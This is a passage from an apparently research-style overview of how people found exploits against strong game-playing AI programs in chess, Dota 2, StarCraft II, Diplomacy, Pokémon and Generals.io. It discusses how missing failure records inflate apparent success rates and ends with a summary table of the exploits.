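The Generals.io program stayed online for two months without a reported exploit. People had used KataGo for about three years before a machine found the cyclic attack. Visitors invited to beat the one-on-one Dota bot by any means did so within days, and that invitation may have mattered as much as the number of games. On a public ladder, players lose rating points when an unusual idea fails in its first few games.

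### Missing failures and uncertain strength

Wins over famous programs make the news, but failed attempts usually go unrecorded. A few failures are known because they involved someone famous or entertaining. OG lost with an unusual line-up in front of a large audience, and OpenAI published a game in which the Dota personality SirActionSlacks tried and failed to distract the one-on-one bot with couriers, the units that carry items.

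Where full counts exist, people succeeded less often than the individual stories suggest. They won about 1 per cent of the games they finished against OpenAI Five and 18 per cent against the Generals.io program, and the Diplomacy experts scored well below an equal share once the program used search. There is no such count for Nakamura's attempts against Rybka, and the report on the 1,000 games against the one-on-one Dota bot does not give the number of human wins. Some of the difference may reflect how hard the programs were to beat, but success looks more common when only successes are recorded.

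Later summaries can overstate the evidence. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that people could find strategies that consistently exploit the programs for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. For Dota 2, this fits the results against the one-on-one bot and one team's results against OpenAI Five. For StarCraft, MaNa's single live win isn't enough to show that people could exploit the program consistently.

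Because failed attempts are missing from these accounts, as they are for Pelrine's wins, we know less about how often people succeed than about whether they can. The evidence that people found an exploit unaided is reasonably secure for the one-on-one Dota bot, whose developer described the exploits that beat it, and for the chess blockades, which more than one observer reported.

AlphaStar and the Diplomacy and Pokémon programs were not clearly superhuman, so a loss to a strong player needs no special explanation. OpenAI Five was superhuman only in a reduced version of Dota, if at all. Rybka and the one-on-one Dota bot are therefore the best examples of people finding a weakness in a superhuman program by themselves. Both losses came in fast games, where the programs had little time to correct a mistake, and neither method is known to have produced a long run of wins like Pelrine's 14 out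 of 15.

| Program | Superhuman at the time? | Who found the exploit, and with what help? | Short description | Did it keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka, chess, 2008 | Very probably, especially in fast games | Masters playing online, by trial and error | Lock the pawns, give up material, and let the engine open the position to avoid a draw | Repeated draws; one well-documented win |
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot, 2017 | Probably | Pajkatt and event visitors; no program known to have helped | Buy unusual early items, or lead the bot's creeps away from its tower | OpenAI added the early wand to training; later results of the other exploits unknown |
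| OpenAI Five, Dota 2, 2019 | Probably, with 17 heroes | Public teams sharing ideas online | Avoid large battles, cut off creeps and attack buildings with invisible heroes | Ten straight wins for one team; then access ended |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II, January 2019 | Not clearly | MaNa, during a live game | Threaten the base repeatedly so that the army keeps turning back | Worked throughout one game; never retested in public |
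| Diplomacy programs, 2020 | No | Two invited experts | No simple method reported | Experts did well until the program used search |
| Pokémon program, 2025 | No | Strong players, through repeated games | No simple method reported | Strong players could beat it after enough games |
| Generals.io program, 2026 | Yes, on the public ladder | No exploit reported | – | – |
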